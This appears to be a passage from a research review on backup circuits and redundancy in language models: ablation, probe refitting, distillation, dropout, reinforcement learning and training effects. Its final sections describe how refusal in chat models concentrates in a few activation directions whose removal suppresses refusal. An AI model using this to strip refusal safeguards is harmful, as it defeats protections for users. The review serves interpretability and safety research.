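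Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed such a line, all with negative slopes. This fits the earlier finding that the backup name movers' output grew gradually as the name movers were turned down.

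The response is linear only within the core's natural range and levels off beyond dose −1. Ahmad and colleagues chose their components because the weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood, so the share with negative slopes is weak evidence about models in general.

"Own", a component's contribution at dose 0, is the number that matters when looking for a backup. If it is clearly positive, the component gets information about the answer from somewhere other than the core. If it is near zero, the component only reacts to the core and can't replace it, even if the slope is steep.

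### Refitting the probe

Removing a concept's direction raises the same problem, because a model can hold the concept along other directions. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), an activation h = (y, y) stores y twice, and a probe trained to read y happens to use the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read y from the second copy.

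The result depends on which copy the model's later layers use, so it doesn't show whether the model needs y. The behaviour collapses if they use the first copy, even though y is still there, and stays the same if they use the second, even if the model needs y.

Jiang tested this on small transformers and several kinds of recurrent model, all with four layers and activations of 128 numbers. Each model learned to track one of three things: whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the result of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the old accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

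The remedy is to train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what remains, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. The experimenter then removes all the collected directions at once while the model runs, and compares the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size (a subspace is all the combinations of a given set of directions).

On the bit and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the models hardly used the information the probe detected. Removing the whole subspace reversed that conclusion, eliminating 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and model type. Removing random subspaces of equal size eliminated at most 3.9%.

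The method has several weak points:

- In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. A large drop in accuracy still means something in such a run, but the absence of a drop would not.
- On the bracket task, 100 directions make up most of the activation, and removing random ones cost 31% to 64%. At 32 directions the comparison was clearer for the transformer, with a loss of 83% against 4%.
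- In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, removing 256 of 768 directions cost 89% and 71% on the bit task, against under 3% for random subspaces. But only 4 of 16 runs across the bit and bracket tasks reached chance.
- The random subspace matches the erased one in size, but not necessarily in how much the activations vary within it. Most of the probe directions that Jiang measured held tens of times more variation than a random direction, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more of the activation.
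- Linear probes can't detect a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly.

In one run on the bit task, after 23 directions were removed, a new probe scored 51.4%, where chance is 50%, yet the model lost no accuracy. The model may have kept the information in a form that no linear probe could read, so a probe score near chance does not prove that a backup is absent.

### Units and directions

Ablating a single unit can understate a concept's importance even more than removing a single direction. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model in which some MLP neurons compute explicit logical combinations such as "A and not B", making some of those neurons readable. One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words, but ablating it changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001.

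Oskin then removed the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal length. For a second unit, which tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Many units write along each direction, so removing the direction takes away all their contributions, while ablating a unit removes only one. However, removing a random direction may do very little damage, so these large ratios don't necessarily mean the damage was large, and they come from one model with an unusual design. Jiang's results also show that other copies may remain after a single direction is removed.

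The same model shows redundancy across layers. Removing the logical units from any one of the deeper layers did little harm, but removing them from all layers raised the loss by 5.16, more than the sum of the single-layer increases, which was about 3.5. However, removing an equal number of ordinary neurons from every layer raised the loss by 4.63, so Oskin attributes most of the joint effect to general dependence among the layers, not to anything special about the logical units.

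### Searching again after the circuit is gone

A researcher can remove the known circuit and search for a new one, instead of scoring candidates one by one. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this for animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They ranked the connections between components in GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and kept the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the difference between such sentences.

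Disabling the top 20 connections left less than 6% of the difference, while disabling every other set of 20 tested left at least 58%. When the search was repeated without those 20 connections, the best new circuit also restored less than 6%. When the search excluded the whole original circuit, the best new one restored less than 0.05%. By contrast, removing the name movers barely lowered the margin.

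Punzo and colleagues conclude that no strong compact backup exists under their procedure, but they don't rule out a backup spread over many connections or one that a different measure would reveal. The way they disabled connections may also have made it harder for a backup to take over. They replaced each connection's signal with the one from the opposite sentence, which corresponds to dose −1 rather than dose 0, so a backup would have to outweigh a false signal as well as replace a missing one. One of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP layer, and a backup might need that connection too.

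Training can also make a behaviour rarer without removing the circuit behind it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied models that change their answers because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods that reward giving the same answer with and without the hint. All four made the models follow the hint less.

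Gupta, Zhang and Jin already knew which attention heads carried the hint to the answer. For the errors that hints still caused in the trained models, they reset those heads to their values on the prompt without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, roughly the same share as in the original models, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The circuit therefore still worked in the trained models when a hint caused an error.

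To locate the change, the researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For two of the methods, copying either block before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. Training seems to have weakened the signal reaching the circuit. Training for these two methods used hints placed before the question, and it removed less than a tenth of the hint-following when the hint came at the end of the prompt. A test with hints only in the training position would have missed this failure. The Llama results on the circuit come from a single training run per method.

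All these experiments test only a few of the possible combinations of components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. If an explanation treats some parts of a model as unimportant for an input, it should be possible to remove those parts in every combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Removing them all at once is a weaker test. If one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

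Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 active parts, of which about 205 matter at a typical token. They couldn't try every combination of the rest, so they used an optimizer to search for the most harmful one. They measured harm by KL divergence, which is 0 when the output probabilities don't change. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Their decomposition fails the standard under a longer search, although they doubt that a good explanation must withstand every such attack. When a search finds no harmful combination, a longer search might still find one.

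### A test procedure

A claim that training removed a backup requires the same tests before and after training, since the backup must first be shown to exist. A reasonable order is:

1. Remove the primary set at several strengths, holding normalization fixed. If the behaviour disappears, no backup replaced the set under that ablation. A backup may still exist if the ablation also cut off its input or introduced a false signal.
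2. If some of the behaviour survives, run conditional co-ablation, with matched wrong sets as a control. If no component grows in importance, no single component has become necessary. Several backups may still be covering for each other.
3. Add the strongest candidates to the removed set, repeat the scan and search for harmful combinations. If none turns up, this counts only against combinations that the search could have found.
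4. For a direction, refit probes until none beats chance, remove the whole subspace and compare the damage with that from random subspaces. If the behaviour survives, it doesn't depend on linearly readable information at that layer, but it may depend on a nonlinear code or another layer. If a probe still beats chance, survival shows nothing.
5. Test the trained model on inputs unlike those used in training, and again after brief further training. If the behaviour doesn't return, it is absent under those conditions, but other inputs or longer training might still bring it back.

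## Which training conditions build redundancy?

Hierarchical structure in the training data and long training are the most plausible sources of redundancy in language models, but the evidence for both comes mainly from small models. Dropout, the usual explanation, builds redundancy in some tiny networks, but it can't be the only cause because McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it. The role of reinforcement learning is disputed, and the two main studies of it didn't look for backups. Developers can also deliberately add extra routes to a safety behaviour, but the backups in GPT-2 small arose unintentionally.

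### Hierarchical data

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) argue that redundancy appears in so many language models because several parts of a text point to the same subject. In an article about football, for example, a reader could infer the subject from a paragraph about an injury or from one about a transfer fee. A model therefore learns several components that each help to infer the subject, and it can lose one of them and still get the subject right.

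In their theory, a global hidden variable (the article's subject) influences local ones (the subjects of its paragraphs), and both influence the words. They make three main assumptions about such data:

- Some words depend on both levels at once.
- The earlier text contains information about both levels.
- Separate passages give independent evidence about the global variable. Once we know the article's subject, the subject of one paragraph doesn't help us guess the subject of another.

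The evidence from separate passages then adds up. With two possible subjects,

log odds = log prior odds + evidence from passage 1 + evidence from passage 2 + …

where each passage's evidence is the log of how many times likelier it is under one subject than under the other. Suppose football and cooking are equally likely at first, and each of two paragraphs is nine times likelier in a football article. One paragraph makes the odds 9 to 1, or 90%. Both make them 81 to 1, or 98.8%. A model that can no longer read one of the paragraphs loses half of its evidence, but its confidence only falls from 98.8% to 90%.

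Rohweder and colleagues also make two assumptions about the model. First, they assume that learning from one passage barely disturbs what the model has learned from another, because the gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights) are almost at right angles. They use this to argue that different components will specialize in different pieces of evidence. Second, they assume that the right token's score is a concave function of what the redundant components contribute, so each further contribution raises it by less.

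Their main theorem states that when two components specialize in separate evidence for the same global variable, ablating one of them doesn't lower the right token's average score. This is a stronger claim than the football example supports, and stronger than what Rushing and Nanda measured, since the self-repair they found was incomplete on average.

The proof relies on the doubtful assumption that the ablated component's contribution averages about zero once the subject and the other components' output are known. To illustrate its effect, suppose the score is the square root of the total contribution, the other components contribute 4, and the ablated one contributes +1 or −1 equally often. The average score is (2.24 + 1.73)/2, or 1.98, with the component and 2 without it, so ablation helps slightly. But a component that has correctly inferred the subject should push toward the right answer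 on average. If it always contributes +1, ablating it lowers the score from 2.24 to 2. Because of diminishing returns, this loss of 0.24 is still smaller than the full point the component would add on its own. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect partial redundancy but only weak reason to expect complete redundancy.

Rohweder and colleagues tested the idea on artificial sequences of 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments. Each sequence had one global state with four possible values, and each segment had a local state with 16 possible values. Six tokens in each segment gave evidence about its local state, and the segment's last token depended on both states. A "flat" version of the data kept the same segments and similar token statistics but had no global state. The researchers trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, with one model in each pair trained on the original data and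 the other on the flat data. They then zero-ablated single attention heads and measured how much later layers increased their support for the right token.

Later layers compensated clearly in the models trained on hierarchical data and hardly at all in the others. By the end of training, the average difference within pairs was 1.82 times the standard deviation of those differences. When the team ablated whole layers instead, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

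The result fits the theory, but the flat data also left no use for heads that carry information between segments, because nothing in one segment helped to predict the last token of another. Removing a useless head leaves nothing to repair. The check on the gradient assumption is weak too. The assumption requires every pair of components to have nearly unrelated gradients, but the reported number is the similarity of the least similar pair among all 1,128 pairs of heads. The experiment also doesn't separate backups from other mechanisms of self-repair, such as a later component that stops opposing the ablated one.

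A second experiment used text-like data and models with 17 million parameters. One model learned from an artificial grammar in which documents contain sections, paragraphs and sentences, and each document has its own preferred words. Another learned from sequences in which each token depends only on the few before it. Rohweder and colleagues ablated a layer and examined the next one. Of these small models, only the grammar-trained one compensated, and it compensated more than OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language with about 60 times as many parameters. They expect redundancy to increase as models grow and reason over deeper hierarchies, but neither experiment varied the depth of the hierarchy, and this comparison does not suggest that larger models compensate more.

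### Dropout

Dropout gives a network an obvious reason to keep copies. If training drops each copy of some information independently with probability 0.1, a single copy is missing 10% of the time. Two copies are missing together 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and three 0.1% of the time. The benefit of another copy shrinks quickly:

| Copies | All missing at dropout rate 0.1 | Gain from the last copy | All missing at dropout rate 0.5 | Gain from the last copy |
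|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | 50% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 9 points | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 12.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.09 points | 6.25% | 6.25 points |

Each copy also uses capacity. If that capacity could instead reduce errors elsewhere by 0.5 percentage points, three copies would be worth making at a dropout rate of 0.1, and seven at a rate of 0.5.

A network with three copies is well protected against random losses of the size used in training, but not against much larger ones. If we remove half of its components at random, we lose all three copies about 12.5% of the time, and if we remove 80%, about 51% of the time. Someone who knows where the copies are can remove all three deliberately.

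Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, also reasoned that a network will make only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. Their experiments used image classifiers far smaller than today's language models, but still show where the argument holds. The researchers trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some with the true labels and others with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize.

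All the networks kept nearly all of their training accuracy as long as the fraction of ablated units stayed below the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the memorizing networks deteriorated quickly. The networks trained on true labels, which had a real pattern to learn, lost accuracy more slowly, and a dropout rate of 0.1 made them about as robust as a rate of 0.3. The dropout rate therefore roughly predicts the limit of robustness only for networks that memorize their training data.

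Memorization also made networks more fragile when they were trained without dropout. Morcos and colleagues found that, across three image datasets, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels. They suggest that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to hit a necessary part. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalized best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Memorized content in a language model may still have backup, since McGrath and colleagues measured substantial compensation on factual recall, which depends on memorized facts.

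Later studies disagree about whether dropout increases redundancy. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) found that it does in networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They counted information as redundant if several neurons each provided it on their own. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5, redundancy rose, and the networks could lose more neurons before failing.

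How much dropout protected the networks depended on the task. Networks trained with dropout to copy an input bit could lose over half of their neurons without harm. Other networks computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, so neither input is useful alone. Even with dropout, these networks failed quickly when Proca and colleagues removed the most synergistic neurons first.

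In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) give indirect evidence that redundant copies take up capacity. They trained small networks on several logical tasks at once and estimated how many features each network effectively used. By this measure, two features with equal shares of the total activation count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Dropout cut the number by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. They suggest that redundant copies of the important features left less capacity for others. But the study didn't count copies directly, and accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may simply have learned less.

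By contrast, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that dropout had almost no effect on redundancy in another set of image classifiers. They pretrained networks at dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, then trained a new linear classifier on a random subset of the neurons in each network's second-to-last layer. They considered a layer more redundant if they could discard more of its neurons and stay close to the full layer's accuracy.

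These findings may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. A new classifier can learn to use information the original network would have ignored, so Nanda and colleagues measured how widely the layer spread its information. Proca's team measured whether the rest of the network still worked without being altered, which is closer to what matters for an ablation.

Width may explain the rest. The standard layer that Nanda's team studied had 2,048 neurons. In a network trained without dropout, they could discard 90% of those neurons and keep at least 90% of the accuracy on an easy ten-class task, so dropout had little redundancy to add. When they shrank the layer to eight neurons, the redundancy almost vanished. Redundancy was also higher with larger pretraining datasets and with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Bereska's team likewise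 found that wider networks responded less to dropout. None of these four studies tested whether the same holds for language models, but if it does, dropout should matter less there than the worked example suggests, because their layers are wide.

### Fine-tuning and longer training

Fine-tuning on a task can make additional heads do the same job as existing ones. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small on the IOI task for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and mapped the circuit at several points. They found that existing heads became stronger and additional heads began to copy names or suppress the repeated one, but they found no new mechanisms. Head 10 of layer 10, a backup name mover, became a primary name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 within three epochs.

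Chhabra and colleagues also ran the original circuit alone inside each fine-tuned model. The difference between its margin and that of the newly mapped circuit gives the contribution of the added heads:

| Epochs | Margin of the full model | Contribution of added heads | Share of the new circuit's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.48 | 10% |
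| 25 | 19.47 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 0.41 | 2% |

The circuit kept growing throughout training, but after 25 epochs the added heads contributed almost nothing beyond what the original heads already supplied. This could mean either that the original heads had become so strong that the added ones no longer mattered, or that the added heads had become redundant, so leaving them out would have little effect while the originals were working. Only removing the original heads and then testing the added ones would distinguish these explanations.

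The negative name movers, which account for part of the self-repair on this task, also wrote more strongly after fine-tuning, even though they work against the right answer. Chhabra's team connect this increase to self-repair but don't measure the repair itself. They found that ablating the original groups of heads changed the margin by more after fine-tuning, but the margin itself had grown several times over, so this doesn't show whether the model repaired a larger or smaller share of the damage.

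In another experiment, the model was fine-tuned to give the wrong name, "John" instead of "Mary". After five epochs the margin had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted "John", and the negative heads had switched to suppressing it. Copy suppression alone would produce this switch, because it suppresses whichever name the model is predicting. Fine-tuning can apparently reverse a behaviour without removing this source of self-repair.

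Redundancy may also accumulate during pretraining. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, ablated heads in Pythia models of four sizes, at a checkpoint soon after they had learned to copy repeated text and again at the end of training. At the early checkpoint, the smallest model needed exactly two heads to copy, a previous-token head and an induction head, and removing either one destroyed the ability. At the end of training, removing any single head from the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters left accuracy at 0.95, the same as in the intact model.

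Dong then looked for the smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroyed copying. The group had one or two heads in the small models early in training and three in the large models at the end, which is a modest amount of redundancy. Because the summary compares small, early models with large, late ones, it can't separate the effect of longer training from that of size. The finding also comes from a single independent researcher, and no one else's results support it here.

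In the same work, Dong tested young circuits more broadly, across seven abilities in three model sizes. In 32 cases, removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random other head left all of it. These results can't show how common early backups are, because Dong selected the 32 cases from 120 by requiring at least two heads that were each necessary on their own. An ability with a good backup for every head would have been excluded.

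Longer training may sometimes simplify a network instead. Bereska's team saw the number of effective features in a small network drop sharply when the network, which had memorized sums in modular arithmetic, suddenly learned the general rule. Fewer features don't necessarily mean fewer copies of a computation, but the result is a reason not to assume that training always spreads a computation more widely.

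### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after further training on mathematics. To estimate how much each connection between layers mattered, they approximated the effect of cutting it alone by multiplying the signal it carried by the gradient of the loss.

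In the three pairs trained on answers the model had just generated, connections generally became more important on average, and the importance was less concentrated in a few of them. In the Mistral pair, for example, average importance on one set of problems rose by 13%, and kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate, fell from 285 to 220. Most exceptions occurred when the analysis covered only the first few tokens of an answer. The fourth pair used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers collected beforehand. In that pair, importance also became less concentrated, but its average did not consistently rise.

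Zhang and colleagues propose that practice on many different solutions forces a model to use circuits that earlier training left dormant, and they describe the result as more redundant. Their measurements don't establish this, because perfectly redundant connections, like the routes of an OR gate, would score zero, and a higher average score could mean that the model now depends more on each connection. If training does activate a dormant circuit, it may turn an existing backup into part of the primary circuit, as happened to the backup name mover in GPT-2 small, without adding a new backup.

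Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, raise a different objection, that a strongly active component need not control what the model gained from training. They multiply the output of each attention or MLP layer k by a gate g, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 under full ablation. For each family of tasks m, they define

control of k over m = (1/ℓ) × (rate of change of ℓ as g moves away from 1)

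where ℓ is the average log-probability of answers verified as correct. The contrast with the earlier study is less sharp than the words "activation" and "control" suggest, since both use gradients to estimate what a small change to one part would do. What Tan and colleagues add is a comparison across tasks.

They arrange the values in a matrix C with one row per task family and one column per component. The shared control score is the largest eigenvalue of CCᵀ divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. It is 100% if every task family depends on the components in the same proportions. With two task families, the score is 50% if they depend equally strongly on entirely different components. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the score is 80%.

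Training with a penalty on this score reduced it to 67.3%, compared with 82.8% for the same method without the penalty. The score was lower in six of seven repeated measurements, but these all used one matched pair of models, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Tan's team also report better performance across several kinds of task.

Lower shared control means that different tasks depend on different components. It doesn't mean that any task has a backup, as four simple arrangements show:

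| Task 1 depends on | Task 2 depends on | Shared control | Effect of ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 50% | Task 1 fails |
| A, with a dormant backup that restores half | B, with a dormant backup that restores half | 50% | Task 1 falls by half |
| A | A | 100% | Both tasks fail |
| A and B, half each | A and B, half each | 100% | Both tasks fall by half |

The first two arrangements have the same score, although only the second has backups, because gradient-based scores like this one miss dormant backups. The score would therefore be the same whether the penalty left each task with its own single point of failure or with several backups.

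Neither study removed a primary circuit and then looked for components that had become more important. Running conditional co-ablation on the same model before and after reinforcement learning would directly test whether the training adds backups, uses up existing ones, or leaves them unchanged.

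## Which training conditions concentrate a concept in one place?

Distillation, refusal training with repetitive wording, and latent adversarial training can all concentrate a behaviour without anyone intending it. Distilled models tend to depend more on single components, while the two kinds of safety training can concentrate refusal in fewer directions. The main studies didn't look for components that take over after an ablation, so it is unknown whether any of these methods also removes backups. Memorization can also make a network fragile, as it did in image classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Developers can also try to place a concept at a chosen site.

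### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 small with its student DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers instead of 12. In their main task, a prompt such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." stops where the next number belongs. The margin is the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt.

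To map each model's circuit, they replaced the output of each head and MLP layer in turn with its average over scrambled sequences, and kept every component whose replacement cut the margin by at least 20%. Each circuit preserved about 80% of the margin on its own. Removing the circuit eliminated the margin in both models. The teacher's margin, 6.12 when intact, dropped to −0.28, and the student's dropped from 3.75 to −0.31.

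They then paired heads with similar attention patterns and compared the effects of ablating them. The last two columns convert their percentages into logits, using each model's intact margin:

| Role of the head | Teacher | Student | Teacher, in logits | Student, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds similar earlier tokens | −27.83% | no counterpart | −1.70 | – |
| Detects the numerals | −33.18% | −87.73% | −2.03 | −3.29 |
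| Moves them to the last position | −41.64% | −72.83% | −2.55 | −2.73 |
| Computes the next number | −34.94% | −77.57% | −2.14 | −2.91 |

The student lost 1.7 to 2.6 times as large a share of its margin as the teacher did, partly because its margin was smaller to begin with. Removing the head that moves the numerals reduced both models' margins by about the same number of logits. Removing either of the other two heads reduced the student's margin more than the teacher's, by 0.8 logits for one head and 1.3 for the other.

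The student's circuit also has fewer parts. One of its MLP layers resembles two neighbouring teacher layers and seems to perform the functions of both. Another teacher MLP layer pushed the model toward repeating the last number, so ablating it raised the margin by 0.15. The student has no counterpart to that layer, which could make the student look less resilient even if no backup is missing, because components that work against the right answer account for part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small.

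Haskins and Adams infer that the student lacks backup heads. A larger loss from a single ablation can't establish this, because it may only mean that the ablated head now contributes more. Their more direct evidence comes from copying correct activations from layer 4 of the teacher into runs on scrambled sequences, which raised the margin by only 0.41. Most of that gain came from two heads, the second of which they describe as a likely backup. In the student, only one head stood out. But they didn't remove the teacher's first head to see whether the second would take over.

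Two other pairs of models showed the same pattern. The table gives the average share of the margin that each model lost when the researchers ablated one component:

| Pair | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.06% | 12.24% | 4.0 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26% | 16.89% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B | 0.84% | 2.20% | 2.6 |

These ratios need correcting because each student has half as many layers as its teacher, and therefore half as many components. If the components simply added up to the behaviour, halving their number would double the average loss, so only the excess over 2 needs another explanation. The averages are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.4% to 18.8% for DistilGPT2.

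The Llama pair gives the cleanest comparison because the student's margin was slightly larger than its teacher's (4.87 against 4.18), so its larger percentage losses don't come from a smaller margin. Eight components in the student each reduced its margin by at least 20% when ablated, compared with two in the teacher. The BERT pair is less consistent. Ablating a numeral-detecting head reduced the teacher's margin by 7% and eliminated the student's, but ablating the last MLP layer reduced the teacher's margin by 77% and the student's by only 5%.

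The study has no control model of the student's size trained without a teacher, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of shrinking the model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka note in *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) that DistilGPT2 started as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. Any backup in a discarded layer was gone before distillation began. The matched heads appear to come from this copying, since in all three pairs the head has the same number within its layer in both models. Minitron's developers likewise removed half of Llama's layers before training the rest to match the original.

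The IOI task can't show whether DistilGPT2 has lost the backups found in GPT-2 small, because DistilGPT2 can't do the task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured its accuracy at 35.2%, against 94.8% for GPT-2, and found no head that performs the name movers' function. The task would otherwise be a natural place to look for lost backups, since researchers know where they are in GPT-2 small.

The student, DistilGPT2, did much better on a task that asks for a later year. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next number should be above 32. DistilGPT2 gave such numbers 87.7% as much probability as GPT-2 did. Head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT2 closely reproduced the attention pattern of head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2. Haskins and Adams had matched the same two heads for computing the next number. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's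 six layers, but two tasks are too few to test this.

### Why refusal occupies few directions

In many chat models, refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on one or a few activation directions, and removing them suppresses much of the refusal behavior. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to training data in which refusals tend to begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

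Consider the activation h from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. Let w_k be the unembedding vector of token k, so that the token's logit is w_k·h, and let p_k be its probability. If the refusal in the training data starts with token r, the training loss for that token is −log p_r, or

loss = −w_r·h + log Σ_k exp(w_k·h)

The gradient with respect to h is

g = −w_r + Σ_k p_k w_k

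Training lowers the loss by moving h toward w_r and away from the average of the vectors for the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal starts with "I", every refusal example pulls h toward the same vector, and the pulls differ only as much as the model's current predictions do.

Stable rank measures how concentrated such a set of vectors is. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix and divide their total squared length among perpendicular directions, giving the first direction as much as possible, then the second, and so on. Then

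stable rank = total squared length / squared length along the first direction

It is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line and 5 if they spread equally over five perpendicular directions.

Labunets proves a simple lemma about the training targets. Represent each example by a row with a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 everywhere else. Rows for different tokens are perpendicular, so each token has its own direction, and the squared length along it is the number of examples that start with that token. The total is the number of examples, N. If the most common token starts c of them,

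stable rank of the targets = N / c = 1 / (largest token frequency)

| How the refusals begin | Largest frequency | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One opening | 100% | 1 |
| Four openings, equally common | 25% | 4 |
| Four openings, split 60/20/10/10 | 60% | 1.67 |
| Two openings, split 60/40 | 60% | 1.67 |

Only the most common opening matters. Splitting the other 40% among more and more variants doesn't raise the stable rank at all.

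The gradients are usually more concentrated than the targets, because the second term of g is similar for many examples. Suppose the model is certain to begin every reply with "Sure", and all unembedding vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Each gradient is then the vector for "Sure" minus the vector for a refusal opening. With n equally common openings, the stable rank of the gradients is 2n/(n + 1), which is 1 for one opening and 1.6 for four. It never reaches 2, because all the gradients push away from "Sure".

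A gradient alone is also not enough to determine how the model's activations will change, because training changes the weights, and the same weight change can affect the activations for two prompts differently. Labunets therefore measured the activation changes directly in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. For each example, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of the reply, recorded how the activations changed, and then undid the step.

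Steps toward refusals moved the activations one way along the refusal direction, and steps toward compliant or random replies moved them the other way. These movements had a low stable rank, around 1 to 3, close to that of the model's actual refusal activations. At a middle layer, however, their main axis only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56, where 1 would mean the same line. The match between the remaining directions at that layer depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the reply was a refusal. The opening words therefore seem to explain the main refusal direction better than they explain the rest of the structure.

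### Varying the opening words

If repeated openings concentrate refusal, varied ones should spread it out. Labunets first tested this without training the model, by pairing the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings. It soon levelled off at the last layer, much as in the "Sure" example, but was about 2.3 times as high at a middle layer.

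Labunets then compared nine sets of 80 prompts that the model already refused. The sets differed in how varied the openings of the dataset's replies were. Sets with more varied openings produced refusal activations with a higher stable rank. For these sets, removing a single direction caused a smaller rise in harmful answers and a slightly smaller fall in refusals. This is weak evidence about training, because the model was the same throughout. The model's own refusals also had much less varied openings than the dataset's replies, so some other difference between the sets, such as the range of topics, may explain the results.

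The fine-tuning experiment is a better test of cause and effect. Labunets taught separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had refusal activations of higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and later layers. They also kept more of their refusals after Labunets removed a single direction.

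Labunets followed two of the copies through training. Removing one direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16. On 40 questions, these are drops of 22 and 15 refusals, so the difference is seven questions in one small model. Even with 16 openings, the removal eliminated many refusals.

The model had also learned to refuse harmful requests before this experiment, so the new training may have extended an existing mechanism to chemistry. The theory and the gradient measurements cover only the first token of the reply, while real training uses every token. Labunets left open whether removing several directions would undo the benefit of varied openings.

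Stable rank doesn't fully predict vulnerability either. Labunets also examined OLMo at successive stages of its original training. The first refusal-trained version and the later ones had similar stable ranks and nearly the same refusal directions, yet removing a single direction suppressed much less refusal in the first version than in the later ones. Something besides the number of directions must have changed, but these versions differ in too many ways to tell what it was.

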